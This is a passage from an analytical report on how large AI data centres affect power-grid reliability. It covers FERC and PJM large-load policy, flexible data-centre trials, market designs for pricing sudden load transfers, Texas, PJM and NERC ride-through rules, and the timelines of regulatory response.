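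In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create new services for data centres that share a site with a power station. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* describes a temporary service that PJM can curtail until grid upgrades are complete. Customers can reserve another service for short periods when the grid has room, but PJM cuts this service before firm service, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. The law firm Blank Rome (2026) reports that FERC largely upheld the order in June 2026.

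PJM also wanted to connect new large customers that bring no power supply of their own. In January, PJM (2026) told FERC that it would cut these customers' additional demand before calling on paid demand response. According to the American Public Power Association, the August version of the plan would have had PJM tell utilities how much to cut and let states decide which large customers to include. PJM attributed 30 of the 32 GW of forecast demand growth between 2024 and 2030 to data centres.

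In October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November, grid operators had filed new proposals, some of them about flexible demand (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

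The rejected plan was also flawed because it ranked customers by when they connected and whether they brought supply, without considering what a cut would cost them. If the live service in the earlier example were new and the training cluster old, a 100 MW cut would cost $200,000 an hour instead of $15,000. Letting the new customer pay the old one to cut in its place could avoid the extra cost.

### Trials of flexible data centres

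In the best-known trial, at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues tested software from the start-up Emerald AI on a cluster of 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. On two days of high demand, the software had to cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. It met the target both times without using batteries. The study appeared in 2025 as *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* and in *Nature Energy* in 2026 as *AI data centres as grid-interactive assets*.

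The researchers assigned each job a flexibility level. The strictest level allowed no slowdown, while the others allowed average throughput to fall by up to 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. The software then limited GPU power, paused jobs or gave them fewer GPUs. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, it met every power target and kept every job within its slowdown limit.

These limits helped make the result possible. Depending on the mix of jobs, they allowed average slowdowns of about 25% to 38%, weighted by the number of GPUs. The researchers chose the limits with advice from industry partners, so the trial does not show how many paying customers would accept them. The researchers had also profiled each job beforehand.

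The cluster was also small. At 400 watts per GPU, it would draw about 100 kW, so a 25% cut is roughly 25 kW. Colangelo and colleagues measured GPU power through software rather than at the site's grid connection. Most of them worked for Emerald AI, which sells the system.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, in London, that was harder in some ways. The trial ran 96 newer NVIDIA GPUs for five days on a 130 kW cluster. Grid partners sent 22 dispatch events, some without warning, and the software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. It met all of the 200-plus power targets in these events. In a simulated emergency, it cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds, or roughly 30 seconds according to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*. Other events required cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten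 hours, and high-priority jobs kept nearly their full speed.

A 40-second response is fast enough for five- or ten-minute reserves but slightly too slow for Europe's 30-second reserve and far too slow to affect a UPS transfer. The independent rack meters gave readings only every 20 seconds or every minute, so they could confirm a ten-hour reduction much better than a 40-second one.

Williams and colleagues also moved work from a cluster in Ashburn, Virginia, to another near Chicago. Each cluster had 80 GPUs and a capacity of 60 kW. When they limited GPU power in Ashburn for three hours, a load balancer sent more requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for the first word of an answer rose by only about 30 milliseconds. A testing tool, not real users, sent the requests. Both clusters are in PJM's territory, so such a shift could relieve a crowded line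 in Virginia but would do little for a shortage across the region.

These trials contributed to DCFlex, a programme run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation. EPRI divides the work into data-centre design, utility programmes, grid planning and energy supply. Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center* reports that DCFlex has ten demonstration sites, some of which will also test flexible cooling.

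Commercial agreements have started to follow. In August 2025, Google announced agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce machine-learning work when the grid is under stress. A World Economic Forum (2026) article, written from Emerald AI's perspective, describes a programme at Silicon Valley Power, the utility of Santa Clara, California, in which Emerald AI manages the flexibility of major data centres so that the utility can offer them more capacity. The article also says NVIDIA, Digital Realty and Emerald AI planned to open a flexible 96 MW data centre in Virginia later in 2026. That site would be about 740 times the size of the London cluster and a much better test of whether the method works at a grid connection.

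### Coordinating two optimisers without sharing everything

A data-centre company with several sites may choose where to run its computing to keep response times short, while the grid operator chooses which generators to run. Even if each solves its own problem perfectly, cheap power can go unused in one area while the computing runs in another.

Dvorkin (2023), in *Agent Coordination via Contextual Regression (AgentCONCUR) for Data Center Flexibility*, connects the two problems through a requested shift of work, $\varphi$:

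$$\min_{p,\,\varphi}\; C(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \in \mathcal{P}(\vartheta), \qquad \vartheta \in \arg\min_{\vartheta' \in \mathcal{W}(\varphi)} L(\vartheta')$$

The grid operator first chooses generation $p$ and the shift $\varphi$ to request from the data-centre company, minimising its own cost $C$. The company then chooses the distribution of work $\vartheta$ that adds the least delay $L$. The sets $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{W}$ contain the options that respect the limits of the grid and of the data centres. A limit on added delay rules out requests that would harm users too much.

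Solving the full problem requires sensitive data from both sides, and the solution may arrive too late for real-time use. AgentCONCUR replaces it with a simple rule:

$$\varphi = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

Here $x$ contains public data, such as electricity demand and prices in each zone. AgentCONCUR chooses the coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ that give the lowest average generation cost over many past situations, whereas ordinary regression would choose them to imitate the best past shifts. Its training includes both sides' constraints. If the rule later produces a shift that either side cannot carry out, both go back to operating without coordination.

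Dvorkin tested this on an 11-zone model of New York State with five data centres, using data from 2018 and 2019. The best possible coordination cut dispatch costs by up to 24.5% when delays could rise by 25%. AgentCONCUR often came close to the best possible savings, though the gap widened as data centres took a larger share of demand. With at least 150 training examples, its shifts never broke a grid limit in the tests, and fewer than 7% were infeasible for the data centres.

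The data-centre company could benefit too. In a separate day-ahead test that allowed delays to rise by up to 100%, its average electricity charge fell from $2.80 million to $2.12 million. The paper reports a 34.5% saving, but the dollar figures imply 24.5%.

AgentCONCUR does not remove the conflict of interest. The model assumes that the company reports its limits honestly and follows every feasible request. It estimates delay from distance and uses a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage. The two sides would still need a contract that divides the savings and specifies what happens if the company refuses a request.

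### When computing is worth more than the power

An opinion piece in Utility Dive quotes David Mytton, a data-centre specialist, calling research on data-centre demand response "completely disconnected from commercial realities". A rough calculation supports this for existing sites. A GPU that rents for an assumed $2 an hour and uses 1.4 kW including cooling earns about $1,430 per MWh, so an ordinary electricity price of $50 per MWh gives its owner almost no reason to switch it off.

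Suppose a site cuts its power by 25% for 200 hours a year. According to studies cited by Colangelo and colleagues, this much flexibility could make room for up to 100 GW of new US data centres. For each megawatt of capacity, the site would give up 50 MWh of computing, worth about $71,500. At PJM's capacity price of $325 per megawatt-day, it would earn only about $29,700 for promising the cuts. The loss could be smaller, because limiting GPU power often slows work by a smaller proportion than it reduces energy use, and a paused job may only finish later. It could also be much larger if the cuts cause the site to miss a service agreement with customers. *Data Center Flexibility* puts the potential loss from a single missed agreement at millions of dollars per megawatt per month.

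Connecting earlier is worth far more than these payments. One megawatt that starts running a year sooner brings in about $12.5 million at the same rental rate, enough to cover the revenue lost to 175 years of such cuts. This explains why the Santa Clara programme offers extra capacity and why so many proposals link flexibility to new connections. But a data centre that already has a full connection gains nothing from these offers, and most of the sites that disconnected in Virginia already had one.

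Payments for flexibility also do little to discourage data centres from disconnecting suddenly. Suppose a 100 MW data centre switches to battery power for ten seconds. Its average use over a five-minute period falls by only 3.3 MW, and at $50 per MWh its bill falls by about $14, regardless of how the sudden drop affects the grid. A training job that swings 50 MW above and below its average every two seconds has the same energy bill as one that draws the same average power steadily.

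### Could a market charge for sudden exits?

Market designers can reply that these costs are missing from the bill only because nobody has priced them. Some markets already base payments on finer measurements than energy bills use. PJM pays for frequency regulation partly according to how well a provider follows a signal that changes every two seconds. Since June 2025, Australia's main electricity market has used four-second data to pay participants that help grid frequency and charge those that harm it.

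Readings taken every four seconds could record most large load transfers, because the demand stays off the grid long enough to show up in them. They could not reliably detect a two-second swing in demand during model training, which requires more than one reading a second. Pricing such swings would require faster meters at each site.

Reserve prices could also reflect the cost of data centres disconnecting suddenly. Suppose PJM had to keep 1,500 MW of generation ready to reduce output in case 60 data centres of 25 MW each disconnected at once. At an assumed $5 per megawatt per hour, this would cost $65.7 million a year, or about $1.1 million per site. If a site could avoid its share by proving that it stays connected, its owner would have a strong reason to replace old equipment or change its settings.

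This only works if each site's charge depends on how likely it is to disconnect during the same voltage dip as its neighbours, and grid operators usually don't have that information. Charging each customer for its own largest possible loss would not address the problem in Virginia, where no load point lost more than 85 MW in July 2024.

An auction could directly set how many sites disconnect. In the disconnection game in the previous section, the cheapest outcome was for seven or eight of the 60 sites to leave. The grid operator could auction eight permits in advance and heavily penalise any site that left without one. The owners of the most fragile equipment would bid the most, so the bids would also show which sites have the most difficulty staying connected.

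Fixing the number of transfers with permits avoids the risk of setting the price slightly wrong. In that game, lowering the charge per transfer from $1,500 to $1,400 let half the sites leave, so a small mistake in the price could take 750 MW of demand off the grid. Permits would have to be local, since a dip affects only nearby sites. If one company owned most of the data centres in an area, it could buy most of the permits or keep their price low.

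Nobody can bid in the three milliseconds before a UPS transfers, so even a well-designed charge would come after the event. It has to work by influencing the equipment an owner buys or the objective programmed into a controller. Chung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenG2G*, suggest that an owner could use a contract's payment to set how its controller weighs computing speed against voltage support. In their simulations, a controller that gave more weight to computing completed more work but allowed larger voltage violations. A fixed UPS threshold has no such weights, so a price would affect it only if the owner changed the setting.

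## Connection rules and emergency orders

A connection rule fixes a site's response in advance, whereas a market pays for it. The owner has to install equipment that keeps the site on the grid through voltage dips up to a stated depth and length. The grid operator can then plan on that behaviour, as long as it has some way to check it.

### What Texas requires

Texas has had such a rule since 1 August 2026. The state's Public Utility Commission approved it on 9 July as NOGRR282. ERCOT's *Large Computational Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026) sets limits for data centres and cryptocurrency mines that count as large loads, which in Texas means 75 MW or more at one site. The customer must comply, not the utility that supplies it. ERCOT plans to propose separate limits for other large users, because their equipment behaves differently.

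A covered site has to stay connected for at least these times:

| Voltage where the site takes its supply (per unit) | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No limit |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds |

The rule also requires a site to stay connected indefinitely at frequencies between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds if frequency falls as low as 57.5 Hz or rises as high as 63 Hz. Neither the July 2026 load transfer nor the Texas event of December 2022 came close to these limits, so the voltage limits matter far more for the kind of event seen so far.

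A site can stay connected without running its servers on grid power throughout a voltage dip. If voltage falls below 0.50 per unit, the site may cut its draw as far as it needs to, even to zero. Between 0.50 and 0.80, sites that complete their connection requirements after 1 January 2028 have to keep drawing power or use a fast transfer scheme. Earlier sites have to keep drawing only if their equipment can do so. Sites that keep drawing may reduce their power in proportion to the voltage, which holds their current steady. During a dip, a site's current may reach at most 150% of its normal maximum, for no more than half a second, so a heavily loaded site cannot hold its power steady through a deep dip.

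The strictest requirements apply after the dip. Once voltage is back above 0.90, the site has two seconds to restore at least 90% of its earlier demand. If it moved its load to another supply, it must start moving that load back within a quarter of a second and reach 90% within half a second.

The rule also bans the dip counters that locked Virginia's data centres onto backup in 2024. Owners whose equipment needs a counter must set it so that the site can take at least six dips in 90 seconds without locking onto backup, which is enough to cover the Virginia sequence.

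The Texas rule is more lenient about high voltage. Until 2028, a site may disconnect if voltage stays above 1.08 per unit for five seconds and its equipment needs the protection. A second wave of transfers like the one PJM attributes to high voltage could therefore still comply with the rule until then.

### One dip through the curve

A hypothetical 100 MW data centre has 80 MW of servers behind UPS units and 20 MW of cooling. A nearby fault pulls voltage down to 0.40 per unit. The breakers open after 0.07 seconds, but voltage at first recovers only to 0.82 and does not pass 0.90 until 0.60 seconds.

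| Time after the fault | Voltage (per unit) | What the site has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.40 | Stay connected for up to 0.25 s; it may stop drawing power |
| 0.07 s | 0.82 | Stay connected, since the dip has lasted less than 2 s |
| 0.60 s | Above 0.90 | Start to recover |
| 0.85 s | Normal | Have begun returning, if it transferred its load |
| 1.10 s | Normal | Draw at least 90 MW, if it transferred its load |
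| 2.60 s | Normal | Draw at least 90 MW in every other case |

The site would fail this test with the default Schneider UPS settings described earlier, because it would take about ten seconds after recovery to reach 90 MW. Schneider's new firmware would meet even the shorter deadline.

If the fault had pulled voltage down to 0.30, the site would have had to stay connected for only 0.15 seconds, and the rule would have let its cooling equipment trip. The target would then have been 90% of the remaining 80 MW, or 72 MW.

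Servers built to the ITIC curve cannot ride through the deepest voltage dips without battery power, even for 0.15 seconds. For these dips, the rule therefore mainly governs how quickly the UPS reconnects to the grid.

The new rule still lets sites disconnect during some long, deep voltage drops. The Texas breaker failure of December 2022 lasted 0.32 seconds. For a fault of that length, the rule would allow a site with voltage below 0.50 per unit to disconnect but require one at 0.60 to stay connected. The rule therefore covers faults that the grid's protection clears normally, but a breaker failure could still cause a large loss of load close to the fault.

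### Older sites and failures

A site is exempt if it was already taking power, or had ERCOT's approval to start, by 14 November 2025. A site under construction is also exempt if its owner had signed the connection agreements and arranged the funding by that date, and either passed ERCOT's connection study or met a narrower test that requires the site to start by the end of 2026. A site loses its exemption if its owner later makes a change large enough to need a new study.

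The cryptocurrency mines in ERCOT's event count, which have the worst record, were running before the cut-off, so they are exempt unless their owners have since modified them. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) warns that exempt sites may have to cut their power use at times if they cannot meet the limits.

Curtailment limits how much demand a single fault can remove, though it doesn't make a site less sensitive to faults. If a fault would disconnect 5,000 MW in one area, as in some simulations reported earlier, ERCOT would have to keep 1,800 MW of that demand off the grid whenever the risk was present. That would hold the sudden loss to its 3,200 MW limit. Owners could then find that an upgrade costs less than the lost computing, so the exemption may be worth less than it seems.

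When a covered site fails to ride through, its owner has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause and report it. The owner then has another 90 days to submit a corrective plan and, once ERCOT approves it, 180 days to carry it out. ERCOT can allow more time, but even without an extension, a faulty setting could stay in place for about a year.

The rule contains no fine for a failure. Its strongest sanction is disconnection, which ERCOT can order only if it decides that a site which has failed poses an imminent risk to the grid. ERCOT can then keep the site off until the owner demonstrates compliance. For a business that depends on uptime, that is probably a greater threat than most fines.

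### Ireland's faster recovery

A proposal in Ireland would require data centres to restore 90% of their demand within 500 milliseconds of voltage recovering. Texas sets the same limit for sites that transfer their load, but gives other sites two seconds.

The size of the grid is a good reason for Ireland to be stricter. Consider a 50 Hz island system with 5 GW of spinning machines and an inertia constant $H$ of 4 seconds (invented figures). If it loses 500 MW of demand, frequency starts to rise by

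$$\frac{50 \times 500}{2 \times 4 \times 5{,}000} \approx 0.63 \text{ Hz per second}$$

Before governors respond, losing that demand for half a second raises frequency by about 0.3 Hz, and losing it for two seconds would raise frequency by about 1.25 Hz. Losing the same demand for two seconds would add less than 0.1 Hz on a 60 Hz system with 100 GW of machines and the same $H$. A recovery time that is safe in PJM could therefore be too slow for Ireland.

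### PJM's proposal

PJM had no ride-through requirement for data centres in its tariff, the set of terms on which customers use its network. FERC criticised this gap in an order in June 2026, a month before the largest load transfer. In the same order, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that has a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site and meets certain other conditions.

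PJM filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November and asked for it to take effect on 16 January 2027. According to PJM (2026), the proposal would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to comply to connect. Existing sites would have a year from the effective date or the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. PJM says the standards would have reduced the effects of the July event if the data centres had followed them.

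PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), published in September, draws closely on the Texas rule. Its voltage table differs only in its lowest voltage range, where a site must stay connected for 0.25 seconds at any voltage below 0.50, which is stricter than the Texas rule for the deepest dips. The draft gives sites two seconds to recover and includes the same ban on dip counters, with the same fallback of six dips in 90 seconds. The November filing may differ in detail.

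The draft also lets PJM set a shorter deadline when an existing data centre contributes to a risk such as voltage collapse or cascading loss of load. PJM could then require the site to comply within 90 days, or sooner if needed for reliability. According to footnotes in the draft, PJM was exploring extensions to both this deadline and the one-year deadline.

Under PJM's draft, sites should keep their power use at its earlier level while frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz. This could discourage data centres from raising or lowering their computing to steady the grid, as in the models discussed earlier. Texas asks for something similar but exempts sites from its frequency ride-through limits when they are providing a reserve service that requires them to cut demand. PJM's draft has no such exemption. Its wording is "should", not "shall", so it may not stop anyone, but the advice needs reconciling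 with frequency response before that service becomes common.

PJM would also regulate data centres less directly than ERCOT does. Under the draft, each transmission owner would set limits at least as strict as PJM's, and the utility or other customer that buys transmission service for a data centre would have to ensure that the site meets them. This arrangement keeps the proposal within the tariff that FERC regulates, so it may avoid the objection about state authority raised against PJM's curtailment plan. The ride-through proposal also has a better chance of succeeding than that plan because FERC complained that the tariff lacked ride-through rules.

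### NERC's alert and standards

NERC, whose standards also apply in Texas, issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), NERC asked transmission owners to update their connection requirements and planners to update their studies. The actions also cover modelling, monitoring, protection and control, according to NERC (2026), which intended them as a stopgap while it wrote standards. They carry no penalties, and the alert imposed no duties on data centres because NERC had no category under which to register their owners.

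On 16 July, FERC ordered NERC to file initial standards by 31 December and a plan for the next phase by 1 March 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). FERC also expected NERC to submit changes to its registration rules by the end of the year. FERC supported the work NERC had already begun but wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable offered. Standards become mandatory and enforceable once FERC approves them.

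Registration determines who must follow these rules. In August NERC (2026) sought comments on two new categories, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. The proposed threshold, set out by Texas RE, is a total connected load of at least 50 MW, supplied through equipment connected at 100 kV or more. This total includes demand across all of a site's connection points. Many of the load points that disconnected in Virginia in July 2024 would probably fall below the threshold if NERC counted each one separately.

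Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, describes the three standards as they stood in August:

- **CLO-001** covers connection requirements, studies and models. Owners would have to disclose their settings for tripping, ride-through and recovery, along with how they expect to use the computers. They would update this information at least every 13 months and show that the models match the installed equipment.
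- **CLO-002** covers operational data and communication. Sites would have to follow the grid operator's instructions, and their staff would need training in taking such instructions by voice.
- **CLO-003** covers recording equipment and protection settings. Recorders at the grid connection would have to measure all three phases separately.

None of the three sets a minimum ride-through time, so a data centre could disclose that it disconnects at the first shallow voltage dip, prove that its model is accurate, and still comply fully.

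The disclosures would still fill some of the largest gaps in what grid operators know, including sites' protection settings. Records of each phase would show voltage dips that look shallow in the combined measure. Better models could show which groups of sites would leave the grid together, so that planners could act before a fault.

A later project covers ride-through. Meier reports that its scope includes voltage and frequency limits, recovery after a fault, and how much current a site may draw during the fault. A NERC working group has recommended a national voltage curve based on a modified version of the Texas rule, and separate frequency limits for each interconnection. The project would also have to set a compliance timeline for existing sites.

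Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that by 15 October the first-phase standards had passed their final industry ballot but still needed approval from NERC's board and FERC. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM made separate submissions to FERC in November. Both were awaiting decisions in early December.

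| | Texas | PJM | NERC, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Before FERC | Before FERC |
| Smallest site covered | 75 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Minimum ride-through | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to restore 90% of demand | 2 s, or 0.5 s after a load transfer | 2 s in the September draft | Not set |
| Existing sites | Exempt if they meet the November 2025 cut-off | A year to comply | Covered if their owners or operators must register |
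| Who has to ensure compliance | The site's owner | The buyer of transmission service, in the September draft | Registered owners and operators, as well as utilities |

None of these rules limits the regular power swings of AI training. A training job could drive an oscillation while voltage and frequency stay within the range where the site must remain connected. PJM says it will develop limits on how fast demand can change, but its November proposal did not include them.

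### The dispute over engineering and cost

The Data Center Coalition, which represents data-centre companies, contested the limits and dates in the Texas rule. In February 2026 it asked ERCOT to move the cut-off for exemptions from November 2025 to January 2027. In March it proposed June 2026 instead, along with different voltage and frequency thresholds and more exceptions. Google supported the March proposal. Other opponents doubted that suitable technology was available.

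The engineering objection has some merit. Many sites follow the ITIC curve, which is much less demanding on their equipment, and some older UPS units cannot ride through disturbances at all. ERCOT replied that modern power systems can meet the thresholds and that it had changed the rule in response to industry comments. Schneider's firmware supports the claim about modern systems for one product family, but it is little evidence for sites with diesel rotary systems or discontinued UPS models.

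The industry estimates that compliance would cost $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $50 million to $100 million for a 100 MW site. If all 10 GW of existing computational load in PJM needed work on that scale, the total would be $5 billion to $10 billion. The actual total would probably be lower, since some data centres in Virginia already ride through grid disturbances and others only need new settings. The industry also has a reason to give high estimates while regulators are still deciding.

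At the rental price assumed in the previous section, one megawatt of GPUs earns about $12.5 million a year, so compliance would cost two weeks of revenue at the low estimate and only a month at the high one. A site that earns less per megawatt, such as a cryptocurrency mine, would find the same cost much harder to afford.

Upgrading every site may not be cheaper than preparing for the loss of their load. The 60 Virginia load points in the earlier reserve example draw 1,500 MW in total, and upgrading them all would cost $750 million to $1.5 billion by the industry's figures. Keeping 1,500 MW of generation ready to reduce output would cost about $66 million a year at the price assumed in that example, so the upgrade would take 11 to 23 years to pay for itself.

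That comparison overstates the case for reserves, because they correct the imbalance but do little about the local rise in voltage that can cause more sites to disconnect. The potential loss is also growing, so PJM would have to buy more reserves each year. But if the industry's figures are right, there is a case for exempting the old sites that are most expensive to upgrade and charging them for the reserves they make necessary. If most sites need only a firmware update, a uniform rule is clearly better.

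### Authority and retroactivity

Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large industrial customers, argued that ERCOT has no power to set standards for retail customers. It first proposed that ERCOT only request information through utilities, and later that the rule offer "guidance" instead of "requirements". The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency businesses, also questioned ERCOT's authority.

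ERCOT filed a response on the legal question in April and kept the requirements. The requirements apply to customers that have or are seeking a grid connection, so ERCOT can argue that they are conditions of access rather than general regulation of a customer's business. ERCOT's board unanimously backed the rule in June. The industrial group moved to intervene in the Public Utility Commission's proceeding on 8 July, but the commission approved the rule the next day. The approval puts the rule into effect but may not end the legal dispute.

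The objection to retroactivity is that the rule applies to owners who signed contracts and committed money between November 2025 and July 2026, before the commission had approved any limits. The power company Vistra proposed moving the cut-off to 10 July 2026, the day after the approval. SB Energy, a developer, asked for an extra year to comply.

Each side has a reasonable case. A developer can hardly order equipment to meet thresholds that are still changing, and ERCOT revised them several times that spring. But if the cut-off were announced for a future date, developers could rush to sign before it, and their sites could then stay exempt for decades. ERCOT's committees first discussed the rule in December, after the November cut-off, so developers had little chance to do this.

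PJM's proposal is less fair to existing sites because it has no general exemption for them. Their owners built to accepted designs and would have a year to change them, although some changes may take several years. Texas avoids this unfairness, but its most sensitive sites remain on the grid.

### Who gives way first in an emergency

Ride-through rules keep demand on the grid when there is enough power. In a shortage, emergency powers override a data centre's own controllers to remove demand.

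Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, deals with sites of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 need equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely when ERCOT orders load shedding. ERCOT can also direct large sites with their own backup generators to run them or cut demand during an emergency. Together with paid services and automatic relays, this produces the following order:

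| Measure in Texas | What triggers it | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Paid reserves and demand response | ERCOT's signal, or frequency at 59.7 Hz for customers with relays | Customers that agreed to it |
| Order to large sites | An emergency that the paid services have not resolved | Large sites with backup generators |
| Manual load shedding | ERCOT's instruction to utilities | Ordinary customers in rotation, and new large sites through remote disconnection |
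| Automatic load shedding | Frequency falling to 59.3 Hz or below | Everyone on the circuits the relays open |

The first three normally happen in order. Automatic shedding can happen before them, because the relays act as soon as frequency falls far enough, even if nobody has declared an emergency. The ride-through rule makes an exception for automatic shedding. Otherwise a data centre would break its duty to stay connected down to 58.8 Hz if the utility's relays opened its circuit at 59.3 Hz.

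An order to use backup generators suits both data centres and grid operators better than disconnection. The servers keep running, and the grid gains the power they would have used. The switch uses the same equipment as an unplanned load transfer, but the operator chooses the time and amount, and can move sites off the grid one after another.

PJM's rejected curtailment plan would have cut new large loads before using paid demand response, the reverse of the sequence in Texas. PJM (2026) proposed a registry of large loads so that its operators would know which sites they could ask to cut demand or switch to backup power. FERC's decision largely leaves states to decide which customers are cut first, so two similar data centres on opposite sides of a state border could rank differently in the same shortage.

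Remotely disconnecting a 1,000 MW campus removes demand as abruptly as a load transfer does. That may be the right response to a deep shortage, but if the shortfall is only 300 MW, it leaves a surplus of 700 MW. A utility can avoid this by disconnecting one building at a time, provided the site has separate breakers and both sides have agreed on the sequence beforehand.

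## Why markets and rules act more slowly than the agents

A UPS can take a data centre off the grid in three milliseconds, while real-time electricity markets set a new price every five minutes. More than two years after the first large load transfer in Virginia, North America still has no common standard for when a data centre must stay connected. The operational delay is the time a control or a market needs to respond during an event, while the institutional delay is the time regulators, grid operators and companies need to agree on a rule and change the equipment.

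### Response times during a load transfer

The figures below come from real events where possible, and otherwise from manufacturers' settings, trials and market rules.

| Layer | Response time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UPS transfer | 3 milliseconds | Schneider's generic settings |
| Protective relays and breakers | 33 to 66 milliseconds | The Virginia faults of 2024 and 2026 |
| Workload controllers | About 0.1 seconds for three GPUs; 30 to 40 seconds for a 130 kW cluster | Laboratory test; London trial |
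| Generator governors | Start within seconds; full response within 30 seconds | European reserve rules |
| Automatic generation control | A new signal every few seconds; minutes to correct a large error | PJM's regulation signal; its recovery in July 2026 |
| Dispatch | Up to five minutes until the next calculation | PJM and ERCOT |
| Operator action on voltage | About three to seven minutes | Dominion's switching in 2024 and 2026 |
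| Ordered move to backup generators | 15 minutes | PJM's emergency procedure |
| Demand response | 30 minutes to two hours | PJM's notice periods |
| Day-ahead market | 13 to 37 hours | PJM's 11 am bidding deadline on the previous day |

The notice periods for demand response come from PJM (2026). The 15-minute figure comes from ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory. It reports that PJM warned large customers on 2 July 2026 that they might have to switch to their own generators, but never ordered them to do so.

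When a voltage dip lasting 0.05 seconds reaches a single site with Schneider's default settings, the UPS moves the servers to battery within three milliseconds, so the site leaves the grid before any other layer can act. The relays and breakers clear the fault about 47 milliseconds later. With the default delay and ramp, the load is fully back on the grid after about 11 seconds.

During those 11 seconds, governors start to reduce output and automatic generation control sends a few new signals, but most power stations have barely begun to follow them. A five-minute dispatch calculation has only about a 4% chance of falling in that window. The load returns before an operator could do much.

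When a data centre's dip counter locks it onto backup power, the site stays off the grid for hours. That gives dispatch and operators plenty of time to cut generation and lower the voltage, but only the site's own staff can reconnect the load.

Slow layers can also respond to a disturbance that has already passed. If dispatch runs while 1,500 MW of load is on battery and that load returns to the grid a minute later, the new schedule is 1,500 MW too low. Governors and automatic generation control then have to make up the difference until the next dispatch run.

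### From the first event to a ride-through standard

The institutional sequence begins with the load transfer of July 2024.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step | Months since the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | Data centres in Virginia drop about 1,500 MW | – | 0 |
| 8 January 2025 | NERC publishes its review | 182 | 6 |
| 9 September 2025 | NERC issues a Level 2 alert with recommendations | 244 | 14 |
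| 18 March 2026 | NERC accepts a project to write standards | 190 | 20 |
| 4 May 2026 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert with essential actions | 47 | 22 |
| 16 July 2026 | FERC orders NERC to file standards by 31 December | 73 | 24 |
| November 2026 | NERC files with FERC | About 120 | 28 |
| 2027 | NERC expects to include ride-through in a standard | – | 30 to 42 |

Most of this time passed before anyone started writing a standard. NERC's *Incident Review* ended with basic questions, including what counts as a large load and whether NERC should register them. NERC took until April 2026 to propose a definition. *Large Load Accelerated Action Plan* (Henry, 2026) describes NERC's later aim of moving "at the speed of risk". Once the project began, the first standards passed their final ballot within seven months.

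Meanwhile, the largest load transfer grew from about 1,500 MW to 3,800 MW in July 2026. The July 2026 transfer and FERC's order were six days apart. That growth is equivalent to doubling every 18 months, although a few events can't establish a trend, and the February 2025 loss was no larger than the first. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, the two northern Virginia clusters peaked separately at 4,248 and 2,186 MW, so the July 2026 loss was about 60% of their combined maximum. Unless the clusters grow, a future loss there could exceed that one by at most about 2,600 MW.

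Computational load will probably grow. PJM forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030, or roughly 600 MW a month. Every site that connects before a rule takes effect adds to the older designs that the rule must exempt or change.

Texas seems much faster when measured from ERCOT's proposal, which was dated 14 November 2025 and took effect 260 days later, on 1 August 2026. NERC's drafting took about as long, but Texas set numerical limits on ride-through, which NERC's first phase did not. Texas's advantage is smaller when measured from when the problem appeared, because ERCOT had recorded mines losing up to half their demand in a single dip in November 2023.

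Solar and wind power went through the same process earlier. Their inverters, which convert direct current for the grid, often had settings that disconnected them during minor disturbances. In August 2016, southern California lost about 1,200 MW of solar power after a wildfire caused faults on transmission lines. PJM says it and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019. FERC ordered a work plan for inverters in November 2022, according to NERC (2025), and approved a mandatory ride-through standard in July 2025. It did not approve related standards for modelling inverters until February 2026, according to Texas RE.

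| Equipment | Early loss | Ride-through rule | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverters, national | August 2016 | FERC approval, July 2025 | 107 |
| Computational load, Texas | November 2023 | In force, August 2026 | 33 |
| Computational load, PJM | July 2024 | January 2027, if FERC accepts PJM's date | 30 |
| Computational load, national | July 2024 | Expected in 2027 | 30 to 42 |

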